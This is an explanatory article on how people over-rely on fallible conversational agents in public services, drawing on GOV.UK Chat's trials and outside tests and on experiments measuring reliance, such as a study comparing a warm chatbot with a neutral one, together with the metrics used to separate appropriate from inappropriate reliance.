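# Measuring over-reliance on confident but fallible conversational agents in public services

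## What is over-reliance, and why does it matter when a public service answers through a machine?

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer from an automated system. It has become a practical concern for public services because hospitals, museums, tax offices and government websites now answer questions through conversational agents, programs that reply in ordinary written or spoken language. Most new agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluently. Such a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, which is usually worded as smoothly and confidently as a true answer. The person asking must then decide what to do with a reply that shows few outward signs of being wrong.

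A hospital information desk can illustrate the main terms. Suppose the hospital replaces the night clerk with a screen where visitors type their questions. The screen is a conversational agent. An embodied agent is a conversational agent with a visible body, either a character on a screen, such as an animated receptionist who speaks the answers, or a physical machine, such as a robot by the lifts. A visitor asks where the eye clinic is. Her trust is her attitude that the agent will help her when she cannot be sure of the outcome. She might express it on a questionnaire by rating the agent six out of seven for dependability. Her reliance is the observable act of using the answer, in this case taking the lift to the floor the agent named.

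Suppose the clinic moved from the third floor to the fifth last month. If the agent answers "third floor" and she goes there, she has over-relied. If it answers "fifth floor" and she ignores it because an old leaflet says third, she has under-relied, meaning she rejected a right answer. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones because you can tell them apart. In this case, she would go to the fifth floor if the sign beside the lift agreed with the agent, and ask a nurse if it didn't.

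Relying on an agent appropriately requires telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A visitor who accepts everything from an agent that is right nine times in ten will reach the right place nine times in ten, but she will also follow every wrong answer. Her good results come from the agent's accuracy, not her own judgement. Researchers have several formulas for separating the effects of accuracy and judgement, and all of them require the experimenter to know which answers were wrong.

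### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a person can have one without the other. A man who doesn't trust the hospital's screen may still rely on it for directions at night, when the desk is closed and nobody else is around. A volunteer who trusts the screen may never rely on it, because she already knows the building.

Researchers cannot use a trust questionnaire to count the errors people accept, or infer what people think of the agent from how many of its answers they accept. High trust is not a fault in itself, since some systems deserve it. To call an act over-reliance, an observer needs to know whether the answer was wrong and whether the person used it, and satisfaction surveys do not record either fact.

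According to the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, people follow wrong answers because they miss cues that something is wrong or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Computer Weekly quotes this passage in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

### The position of someone who asks a public service

Much of the research on advice from machines is about people who know something about the subject, such as a doctor who compares a program's reading of a scan with her own. People using a public service are usually less able to judge the advice they get, though the evidence for this is uneven. The best of it comes from one service, GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot the British government built to answer questions from its own online guidance.

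The clearest evidence concerns the institution's name. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, tested several visual designs for its chatbot, some of them deliberately provocative. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. In testing, GDS often found that some users overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because of its link to the trusted brand. These observations come from design research without published counts, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is.

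The idea that visitors ask because they do not know the answer is mostly inference. A parent who asks whether a pay rise will end his childcare support has no answer of his own to compare with the reply. GDS found that some users expected to spot any inaccuracy themselves, but nobody in that research checked whether they could.

Visitors may also ask only once. A person who renews a passport every ten years doesn't get the practice that teaches a daily user where a tool fails. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives usage figures that indirectly support this. They work out at a little over two questions per person in a trial on the web and about four in a four-week trial on phones. These averages don't show how many people asked a single question, but if one answer in ten is faulty, two to four answers are far too few for a person to learn that.

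Hurry is the least supported explanation for over-reliance. Satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers, so people want speed. It is plausible that people in a rush check answers less, but the GDS trials did not test this.

### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to launch

GOV.UK Chat began as a prototype in July 2023. It uses retrieval-augmented generation: the system searches a store of GOV.UK pages for passages close in meaning to the question, passes them to a language model, and instructs the model to answer only from them. This reduces the risk of invented answers but does not remove it, because the search can fetch the wrong passage and the model can drop a condition from the right one.

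*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), published by the Government Digital Service (GDS) in January 2024, describes three internal phases, followed by a test with a dozen users and a private pilot to which GDS invited 1,000 people. Of the 157 people who answered its survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Expert assessors were less satisfied. The answers fell short of the highest level of accuracy that GDS wants for GOV.UK, and there were a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users played down or dismissed the risk of error because they considered GOV.UK credible and believed it had a duty of care.

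By November 2024, GDS could describe the misunderstandings more exactly. Some users believed an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some believed they would notice any error. Each belief gives people a reason not to check. The second is the most understandable because it is partly true. The guidance does come from GOV.UK, but a language model then rewrites it.

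GDS had already tried to warn people with a short text on the start page and then with a separate "before you start" page, but neither worked well enough. It replaced them with a series of messages inside the chat, timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared, and offered two buttons, "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained hallucination and training data, and warned that false information can still sound confident. GDS presented these as limits of all generative AI so that users would not think they were specific to GOV.UK Chat.

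With the new screens, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot can give inaccurate information. GDS called this much higher than before, but it had worded the question differently in earlier tests, so it is unclear how much of the rise the new screens caused. People who understand the warning may still not check the chatbot's answers, which is what the warning is meant to make them do. For the phone version, GDS later cut the introduction to three messages: what the tool covers, a prompt to double-check answers, and how it uses conversation data.

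Much depends on that double-checking. GOV.UK Chat shows links to its source pages beneath each answer, and in testing GDS saw people follow such links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. The tool's official record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (2025), has an entry for human review that describes only one reviewer, the user, who sees the source pages and is encouraged to check them. GDS staff evaluate samples of answers, and a second automated pass screens each reply before it goes out, but no official reads an answer before the user does.

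Two more pilots followed. From November 2024 a web version received 23,838 questions from 10,136 people, and in 2025 a version inside the GOV.UK phone app received 2,670 questions from 641 people. During this work, GDS's accuracy score rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics.

Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and the 90% includes only answers that meet every standard GOV.UK applies to its published pages. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS), an "inaccurate" answer often covers some parts of the question and leaves out others. The share of answers that state something false is therefore probably below 10%, though GDS gave no separate figure. But an omission can still do harm if the missing part is the condition that applies to the person asking. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness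 as separate criteria, and publishing a score for each would show the risk much more clearly than the single number does.

All of these are scores for answers. GDS also ran 99 remote usability tests, analysed 576 surveys, asked 15 people to keep diaries and traced 4,764 user journeys, a large research effort for a public-sector chatbot. But its reported results do not link wrong answers to what the people who received them did next, so they do not measure over-reliance.

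### The launch and the outside tests

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). GDS described its performance as level with the recent pilot but gave no new accuracy figure, so the latest is still 90%. The app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

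At launch, the press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers". The help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), called the tool experimental and warned that AI tools can "confidently provide false information". Someone who reads only the press release has reason to believe the answers are reliable, a belief GDS had spent two years trying to correct.

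The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes guidance for people who cannot pay for advice, put common questions to the chatbot in May and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot answered correctly and thoroughly when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest means filing a tax return. It said that no capital gains tax arises when someone gives a house to a sister, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. Asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension must pay back the winter fuel payment, it opened with a flat "No". That is true only if total taxable income stays under £35,000, and the prompt to check the threshold came further down, so someone who read only the first line would miss the condition. LITRG judged accuracy on tax to be lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered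 only tax.

Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, put his own questions to the government's chatbot, which The Times published and LBC reported in *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. The limit is £100,000, and it is among the better-known traps in the British tax system.

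In *Government launches AI chatbot*, the consumer organisation Which? found omissions that matter for people who ask because they do not know. Its writer asked about tax on rental income and got a fair summary that left out Making Tax Digital, new reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people with more than £50,000 of income. The chatbot gave the thresholds and dates in detail when she asked about those rules by name, but someone who did not already know about them could have missed them.

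The government's response to the criticism, so far as it gave one, came from Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, who told The Times that the bot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human context". It is unclear from LBC's report whether he was responding to Neidle's examples, and the report contains no figures on how often call-centre staff are wrong, so the comparison cannot be checked. The government has also stressed that the tool offers information, not advice. Neidle objects that it "gives the impression it provides advice", and the reply about the pay rise is a fair example, since it told one man what would happen to his own entitlement.

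Which? explains that a taxpayer who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, may have to stand by its mistaken advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on that advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to qualify because the app keeps telling people to check. The warnings that should reduce over-reliance therefore also weaken the claims of people who still rely too much on the chatbot.

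New York City's chatbot for business owners told them that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city closed it after the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026, as VICE reported in *NYC's New Mayor Is Killing the City's Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot*.

### General-purpose models and the missing "I don't know"

People also take questions about benefits and visas to general assistants, which may never consult an official page. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Open Data Institute in London, tested eleven such models, not including GOV.UK Chat. The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and expected answers. These were written in the voices of invented people of different ages, schooling and regions, with phrasing based on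 posts in online forums. Seven of the models were tested on 7,355 of the questions, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, on a sample of 500.

A separate model broke each answer into single claims and checked each one against the facts in the expected answer. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts expected and capped at one. A low value on either lowers the score. Without seeing worked examples first, the models had average scores from 0.75 to 0.87 and medians from 0.86 to 0.96. Averages that far below the medians mean that most answers were good and a minority were very bad. Among the bad ones, the Open Data Institute singled out a reply saying that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate, and another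 that offered a pregnant woman a grant that does not exist in Scotland.

The scores are probably too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.87, although its answers made about 17 more claims than the expected answers did. That is only possible if the checking model credited many claims to a much shorter reference text. The checker, Llama 3.1 8B, was a small model and one of the eleven under test. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised Llama's own score, but report that a hand check of 100 outputs agreed well with the automatic verdicts.

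The most important result for over-reliance is that the models declined to answer only 0% to 1.4% of the time, and never more than 1.6% of the time when they had seen examples. Some of these apparent refusals were probably valid answers, since the detector wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. The models may have hedged more than these figures suggest, because an answer with a disclaimer or advice to see an expert counted as an answer. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a well-informed model would have been right to attempt nearly all of them. But the models also attempted the questions they got badly wrong, and readers of those answers received no refusal that might have sent them elsewhere.

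GOV.UK Chat behaves differently, partly because GDS would rather it gave a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one. It answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. The two sets of figures come from different questions and counting methods, so the gap between them is only indicative. The chatbot's caution can also leave users without help. The Which? writer asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, rephrased the question, and still got no answer.

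The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested general chatbots more recently in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the replies by hand. Many answers were reliable. Recurring faults included old figures presented as current and rules from one UK nation presented as if they applied in all four. A person in Cardiff or Belfast would have no easy way to notice that a rule came from another nation.

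## How do experiments catch people accepting answers they should have questioned?

Experiments can show what people do after reading a wrong answer, because the experimenters know which answers are wrong and record what each participant decides. The GOV.UK Chat trials did not show this. The experiments differ mainly in when participants see the advice and where the wrong answers come from.

### First answer, advice, final answer

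Many experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor design, which comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. A person (the judge) decides, receives advice from an advisor, and may then change the decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of such studies with an AI system as the advisor to around 2020.

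*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AI systems, used a typical trial design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which encouraged careful reading. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

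Experimenters can see what advice changes by asking people for an answer before and after they receive it. For example, if an eye clinic has moved from the third floor to the fifth, they could ask a visitor where she thinks it is, show her the agent's answer, and then ask where she will go.

| Her first answer | The agent's answer | Her final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (right) | Third (wrong) | Third | She over-relied, and the agent caused the mistake |
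| Fifth (right) | Third (wrong) | Fifth | She kept her own right answer |
| Third (wrong) | Fifth (right) | Fifth | She took good advice |
| Third (wrong) | Fifth (right) | Third | She under-relied |
| Third (wrong) | Third (wrong) | Third | She accepted an error she already believed |

Formulas such as RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance) are built from counts of cases like these.

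The simpler design shows the question and the agent's answer together and records one decision. This is closer to what happens at a real desk, where nobody asks visitors for their own view first. But it shows only whether the person agreed with the agent, and as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, agreement doesn't show whether the person was right beforehand or how the advice changed the answer. Suppose the agent wrongly says "third floor" and 60 visitors in 100 go there. If 30 would have gone there without any help, the over-reliance rate is 60%, but the agent misled only about half of those people. A comparison group that gets no advice would show roughly how many visitors the agent misled, though not which ones.

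*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives two reasons for collecting participants' own answers before showing them the AI's recommendation. Doing so keeps them from fixing on the recommendation without forming a view of their own, and it gives the experimenter a baseline for how well they do alone.

Experiments with the judge-advisor design ask participants for a preliminary decision before showing them the advice. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, list this step among the known methods for preventing over-reliance. Researchers call these cognitive forcing methods because they push people to think before they accept an answer. The over-reliance rate in such an experiment is therefore probably too low for a public service that doesn't ask people to decide first. Participants may also defend the answer they have just committed to, which would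 lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance. And a visitor who asks because she has no idea can only guess, so her first answer means little.

Some experimenters shorten the procedure by showing advice only when it contradicts a participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this design because, in a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. But participants learned that receiving advice meant it disagreed with them, whereas an agent at a service desk replies whether or not it agrees with the visitor. The design also cannot detect when a wrong answer makes a mistaken visitor more confident.

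### Where the wrong answers come from

Experimenters put wrong answers, called planted errors, into the agent's replies on purpose, so they know exactly what is wrong and can give every participant the same mistake. The main drawback is how often the errors appear. Experimenters need plenty of wrong answers to get a usable count, so a laboratory agent may be wrong half the time, while GOV.UK Chat falls short of its publisher's standards in about one answer in ten. Participants might become suspicious of an agent that is wrong so often. If they do, they will accept a smaller share of its wrong answers than they would from a service that is usually right and so gives them little reason to check.

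Experimenters can instead let the model make its own mistakes, which are realistic by definition. But then they can't choose when the mistakes come, and models tend to fail on harder questions, where people also do worse without help. The mistakes can also disappear as models improve. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to take the questions for *The Decision to Verify* from a public collection that language models had answered badly. Newer models got most of them right, so the researchers kept one and wrote five similar ones. They then sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 until they had a right one and a wrong one for each question, and showed participants those fixed texts. This is a sensible compromise because the errors sound like the model's own and the experimenters still control who sees them.

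In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person or script produces what participants take to be the machine's behaviour. Amiot and colleagues ran one in which 48 people used a messaging platform to answer 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness. Half dealt with "COCCO", presented as a chatbot, and half with "Hugo", presented as a human researcher, but the same experimenter played both from the same script. On ten of the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's first answer, whatever it was, and offered a chance to change it. People changed their answers 63.7% of the time with the supposed chatbot and 31% of the time with the supposed human. When the contradiction came with no hint or argument, they changed them 50% of the time with the chatbot and 12.8% with the human.

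Those differences are large, but the study counted all changes of answer, whether or not they were for the worse. The assistants contradicted both right and wrong answers, so some of the people who changed their answers will have ended up right. The two assistants also differed in speed. COCCO's messages arrived in about two seconds and Hugo's in about twelve, which gave Hugo's partners more time to think.

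A scripted assistant can also make participants suspicious. A third of them remarked afterwards that the assistant might not be leading them to the right answers, and some may have followed COCCO because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because those who followed COCCO most often thought it had hurt their score. But that finding seems to support the explanation, since people who follow advice they think is bad may well be trying to please the experimenter.

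### Random errors, payment, attention checks and a group without AI

Yazan and colleagues randomly chose which three of the agent's six answers would be wrong for each participant. About half the participants saw the right answer to any given question and half saw the wrong one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the agent's errors from the difficulty of the question. They also shuffled the order of the questions.

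Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to care. Without that, agreeing with the agent is the quickest way to finish, and a high agreement rate may show only that people were bored. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question. They describe the £0.10 in one place as payment for each question answered and in another as a reward for accuracy. Even if it was a reward for accuracy, participants could earn at most 60p for being right, on top of about £4 for the average 20 minutes, whereas a wrong answer about tax can cost a good deal more.

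Attention checks show whether participants noticed what the agent said. After each question, Yazan and colleagues asked which option the chatbot had chosen, and they dropped people who failed more than three of the six checks. This is reasonable, because people who never read an answer cannot have relied on it. The researchers also dropped anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Some of those people were surely clicking through for the money, but extreme over-reliers might also accept every answer quickly, so the rule may have removed some of the behaviour the experiment was meant to catch.

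Testing people without AI as well shows what they would have got wrong anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had the same people rank survival equipment with and without a misleading chatbot. Participants' rankings were significantly further from the experts' when they used the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues had no such comparison, so they could measure how often people chose the chatbot's wrong answer, but not how many would have chosen it without the chatbot.

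### An experiment in full: the warm chatbot and the neutral one

Yazan and colleagues wanted to know whether people still over-rely on a chatbot when a web search is one click away. They recruited 231 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants, and kept 199 after exclusions. Participants were 19 to 78 years old, about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and roughly half used chatbots every day.

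Participants answered six factual questions, each with four options. The chatbot's answer appeared with the question, and the button to move on stayed inactive for ten seconds. The study used the design that shows advice immediately, so participants gave no answer of their own first. They could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other source.

The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One was which South American country has the most diverse plant life after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Another was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

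Each participant also used one of two randomly assigned chatbots for the whole session. The warm chatbot gave the neutral chatbot's answers in a friendlier style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer to explore the topic further. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its warmth at 5.66 and the neutral chatbot's at 4.78. Since even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, the experiment compared two degrees of warmth.

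To track whether participants verified answers, the researchers had them install a browser extension that recorded the address of every page they opened during the questions. Earlier work had relied on participants' own reports of whether they had used another source. The extension separated AI sources, such as other chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, from ordinary websites. It did not record what people read on those pages, and participants could delete entries.

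**The mixed models.** Each of the 199 people answered six questions, which makes 1,194 answers, but these are not 1,194 independent pieces of evidence. Some people agree with chatbots all day long, and some questions fool nearly everyone. A mixed model allows for both by giving each person and each question a starting level of its own:

log-odds of agreeing = baseline + effect of warmth + effect of trust + … + this person's tendency + this question's tendency

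The researchers fitted separate models for the chatbot's right and wrong answers, 597 of each. They used two outcomes, agreement (choosing the chatbot's option) and accuracy (choosing the right option). These are the same when the chatbot is right. When it is wrong, a person can disagree with it and still be inaccurate, because two of the four options are neither the right answer nor the chatbot's choice. Effects in these models multiply the odds, which for agreement are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. A multiplier of 2 turns even odds into two to one.

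The table converts their coefficients into multipliers. For the ratings, each multiplier is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which is a typical difference between answers or people.

| | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was right | Odds of agreeing when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 (p = .005) | × 2.0 (p < .001) |
| Warm chatbot | × 1.9 (p = .057) | × 2.1 (p = .030) |
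| Feeling familiar with the topic | × 1.4 (p = .037) | × 1.5 (p = .008) |
| Thinking the question hard for a chatbot | × 0.2 (p < .001) | × 0.15 (p < .001) |
| Confidence in one's own answer | no clear effect | × 0.75 (p = .046) |

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, trust made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, to nearly the same degree whether the answers were right or wrong. Doubt about the chatbot's abilities made them more likely to reject both. When the researchers pooled all the answers, the effect of trust on accuracy disappeared, because trusting people's losses on the wrong answers cancelled their gains on the right ones. Participants did show some judgement, since their odds of agreeing across all the answers were about three times higher when the chatbot was right. But their general attitude to chatbots mostly affected how many answers they accepted, and did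 little to help them tell good answers from bad.

Chatbot literacy came closest to an exception. The researchers measured it by asking people how well they knew seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Higher literacy raised accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong but had no clear effect on the others.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Only 13% never opened another page or wrote to the chatbot. In the statistical models, whether someone checked depended almost entirely on the person and hardly at all on the question. Participants with high trust checked outside websites much less.

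People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = .922). Some did turn to ordinary websites because they believed the question was hard for a chatbot. When asked afterwards how they had decided what to trust, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But the browser logs suggest that for most people, checking was closer to a fixed habit.

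Participants who opened more websites did not tend to give better answers. The most likely reason is that the researchers had picked each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results. A participant who looked up plant diversity could find a Wikipedia entry that ranked Venezuela above Colombia and take it as confirmation of the wrong answer. A person who checks a benefit rule against the official page will usually do better, so the result does not show that checking is pointless.

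Using other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues suggest it as a way to verify answers. Their further analysis weakens the case, because people who opened more AI pages than others were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. That pattern is better explained by differences between people than by a benefit from the second source.

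The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer roughly doubled with the warm chatbot. In the fitted model, the chance for a participant with average ratings rose from about 35% to a little over 50%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold one.

Yazan and colleagues present the effect of warmth as specific to wrong answers, because only that result passes the usual threshold of p = .05. But the effect on right answers was almost as large and only just missed the threshold, and for all answers together p was .077. A simpler reading is that warmth may make people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them. That would still be a problem in a public service, because people would accept more errors.

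Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on checking. Agreement could rise without a loss of accuracy if some participants switched from one wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option. A sample of 199 people may also have been too small to detect an effect on accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments, and four of them criticized the chatbot for it.

**Limits.** Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusually patient or unusually comfortable with being watched. Knowing that their browsing was logged may also have made participants check more than they would at home, as may having a search button under every question. The researchers treat trust as an attitude participants brought with them, but they measured it after the task, when a run of bad answers could already have lowered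 it. The experiment used only six questions, and the right answer to one has since changed. Suriname had the most forest per person during the experiment, and Guyana does now.

### When the advice is a conversation

All of these designs present advice at a distinct moment, which a conversation with a language model often lacks. For example, a visitor asks where the eye clinic is, then whether she needs a referral, then what to bring, and an error in the first reply may shape her later questions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this undermines the judge-advisor design, which needs a clear separation between the person's contribution and the machine's. Replies in full sentences add another difficulty, because a person may accept one claim in a reply and reject the next, or be persuaded by an argument for a recommendation and still not follow it.

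They suggest tracking how much each turn influences the person, measuring how much of the agent's text ends up in the final product, and recording whether people verify the answers. They also propose judging by outcomes, counting people as over-reliant if they rely on the model and don't achieve their goal. This suits questions with no single right answer, but it would wrongly count a visitor as over-reliant if they followed correct directions to a clinic and found it closed for a holiday.

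Liu and colleagues looked for over-reliance in how people interacted with a chatbot. Their 77 participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. The chatbot filled one half of the screen and the task the other, and participants had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked items for survival on the moon or in the desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

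The researchers planted errors in every task and instructed the chatbot to defend them. In the moon exercise, it ranked a box of matches third out of fifteen items and the oxygen tanks eighth, whereas the experts put oxygen first and matches last. The article summary contained 11 altered facts and the travel advice contained 20. For those two tasks, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the ranking, it was how much further the participant's order was from the experts' when the chatbot helped, rescaled so that the least affected person scored 0 and the most affected scored 1. Someone who scored 0 was therefore the least misled in the group, but may still have been misled.

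While participants worked, software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches by computer, and kept the groups whose average over-reliance held up in data they had set aside. Of 154 groups, 54 passed, and 18 of those had clearly high or low over-reliance. From these the researchers drew five signals:

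- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times, and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading first.** In the article and trip tasks, a spell of reading the task page near the start never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high over-reliance switched to the chatbot's window for each item, three or four times in ten seconds. People with low over-reliance read its reply once and then ranked the items on their own.
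- **Rough or fine editing.** In the article task, high over-reliance went with quick scrolling and one long paste, and low over-reliance with small corrections to particular words.
- **Hesitating, then giving in.** In the ranking task, some people paused for a long time, typed and retyped a question to the chatbot, and accepted its answer anyway.

Some of these signals are nearly the same as the behaviour they are meant to detect, since a person who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors will hand in those errors. The scoring can also miss over-reliance, because someone who writes a short summary that happens to leave out the altered facts looks careful without having noticed anything. Each ten-second stretch gets the score for the whole task, so the method cannot show when a person went wrong. Liu and colleagues say that they found correlations and have too little data for a model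 that predicts over-reliance. They also name time pressure as another possible cause of the same behaviour.

The reading signal is consistent with the concern about the judge-advisor design. Several participants with low over-reliance reported forming a rough idea of their own before turning to the chatbot, which the design makes everyone do. This doesn't prove that thinking first protects people from over-reliance, because careful people may both think first and rely less on the chatbot.

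For a public service, where visitors rarely paste anything, the hesitation signal matters most, although it is based on only nine people. One participant reported arguing with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me". Others asked sensible questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful, or objected that there is no air on the moon, but still adopted the chatbot's answer. The researchers had prevented the chatbot from correcting itself, although a real model will sometimes back down. They defend this choice by pointing out that even advanced models often stick to a wrong first reply.

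Yazan and colleagues found that participants with high trust were more likely than others to write to the chatbot and less likely to open any outside source, so some of them were using the chatbot to check its own answers. A service that treats follow-up questions as a sign of careful use will therefore classify some of its most trusting visitors as careful.

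## Which measures separate over-reliance from appropriate trust?

Clicks and follow-up questions are ambiguous signs of reliance, so most researchers count decisions instead. Their conclusions depend on which decisions they count. In an invented experiment, a hospital asks 100 people one question each about its services, and every question has two possible answers. Each person answers, reads the agent's reply and answers again. At first, 40 people are right. The agent gives 80 people a right answer and 20 a wrong one, and 73 people are right after reading its replies.

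### What agreement, switching and accuracy leave out

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the agent's. Here it is 87%, but for 40 of those 87 people the agent's reply only repeated their first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) does not count such cases as evidence of reliance.

The switch fraction covers only people who first disagreed with the agent. It is the share of them who then adopted its answer, here 47 of 60, or 78%. It counts corrections and mistakes alike. Forty of the 47 switched from a wrong answer to a right one and seven from a right answer to a wrong one, but the fraction would still be 78% if the split were 37 and ten.

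Accuracy rose from 40% to 73%. It would have reached 80% if all 100 people had accepted every reply, but then all 20 people who received a wrong reply would have acted on it. When an agent is right much more often than its users, they can score higher on accuracy by accepting every reply than by questioning some of them.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on advice from AI systems, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported the agreement fraction, and eight reported the switch fraction. The wider field probably depends on these measures even more, because the review excluded experiments that reported them without also measuring appropriate reliance in some way.

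### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

A person's first answer, the advice they receive and their final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table divides the 100 invented people among these combinations and adds the labels that Raees and Papangelis found in the literature.

| First answer | Agent's answer | Final answer | People | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
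|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
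| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, which ignores a person's first answer and counts anyone who ends up with the agent's wrong answer as over-reliant. By that count, the invented group contains 17 over-reliers. Ten of them already believed the error before the agent repeated it, and the traditional view does not distinguish them from the other seven, whom the agent misled. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) calls this the view's main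 problem.

Another ten experiments took the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It labels only the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, so it counts a person as misled only if she gave up a right answer. The remaining two experiments took the dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which labels all eight combinations by whether the outcome was good or bad for the person. Its terms can be confusing, because a woman who drops her wrong answer for the agent's right one is said to show "beneficial over-reliance" even though a hospital would want her to switch.

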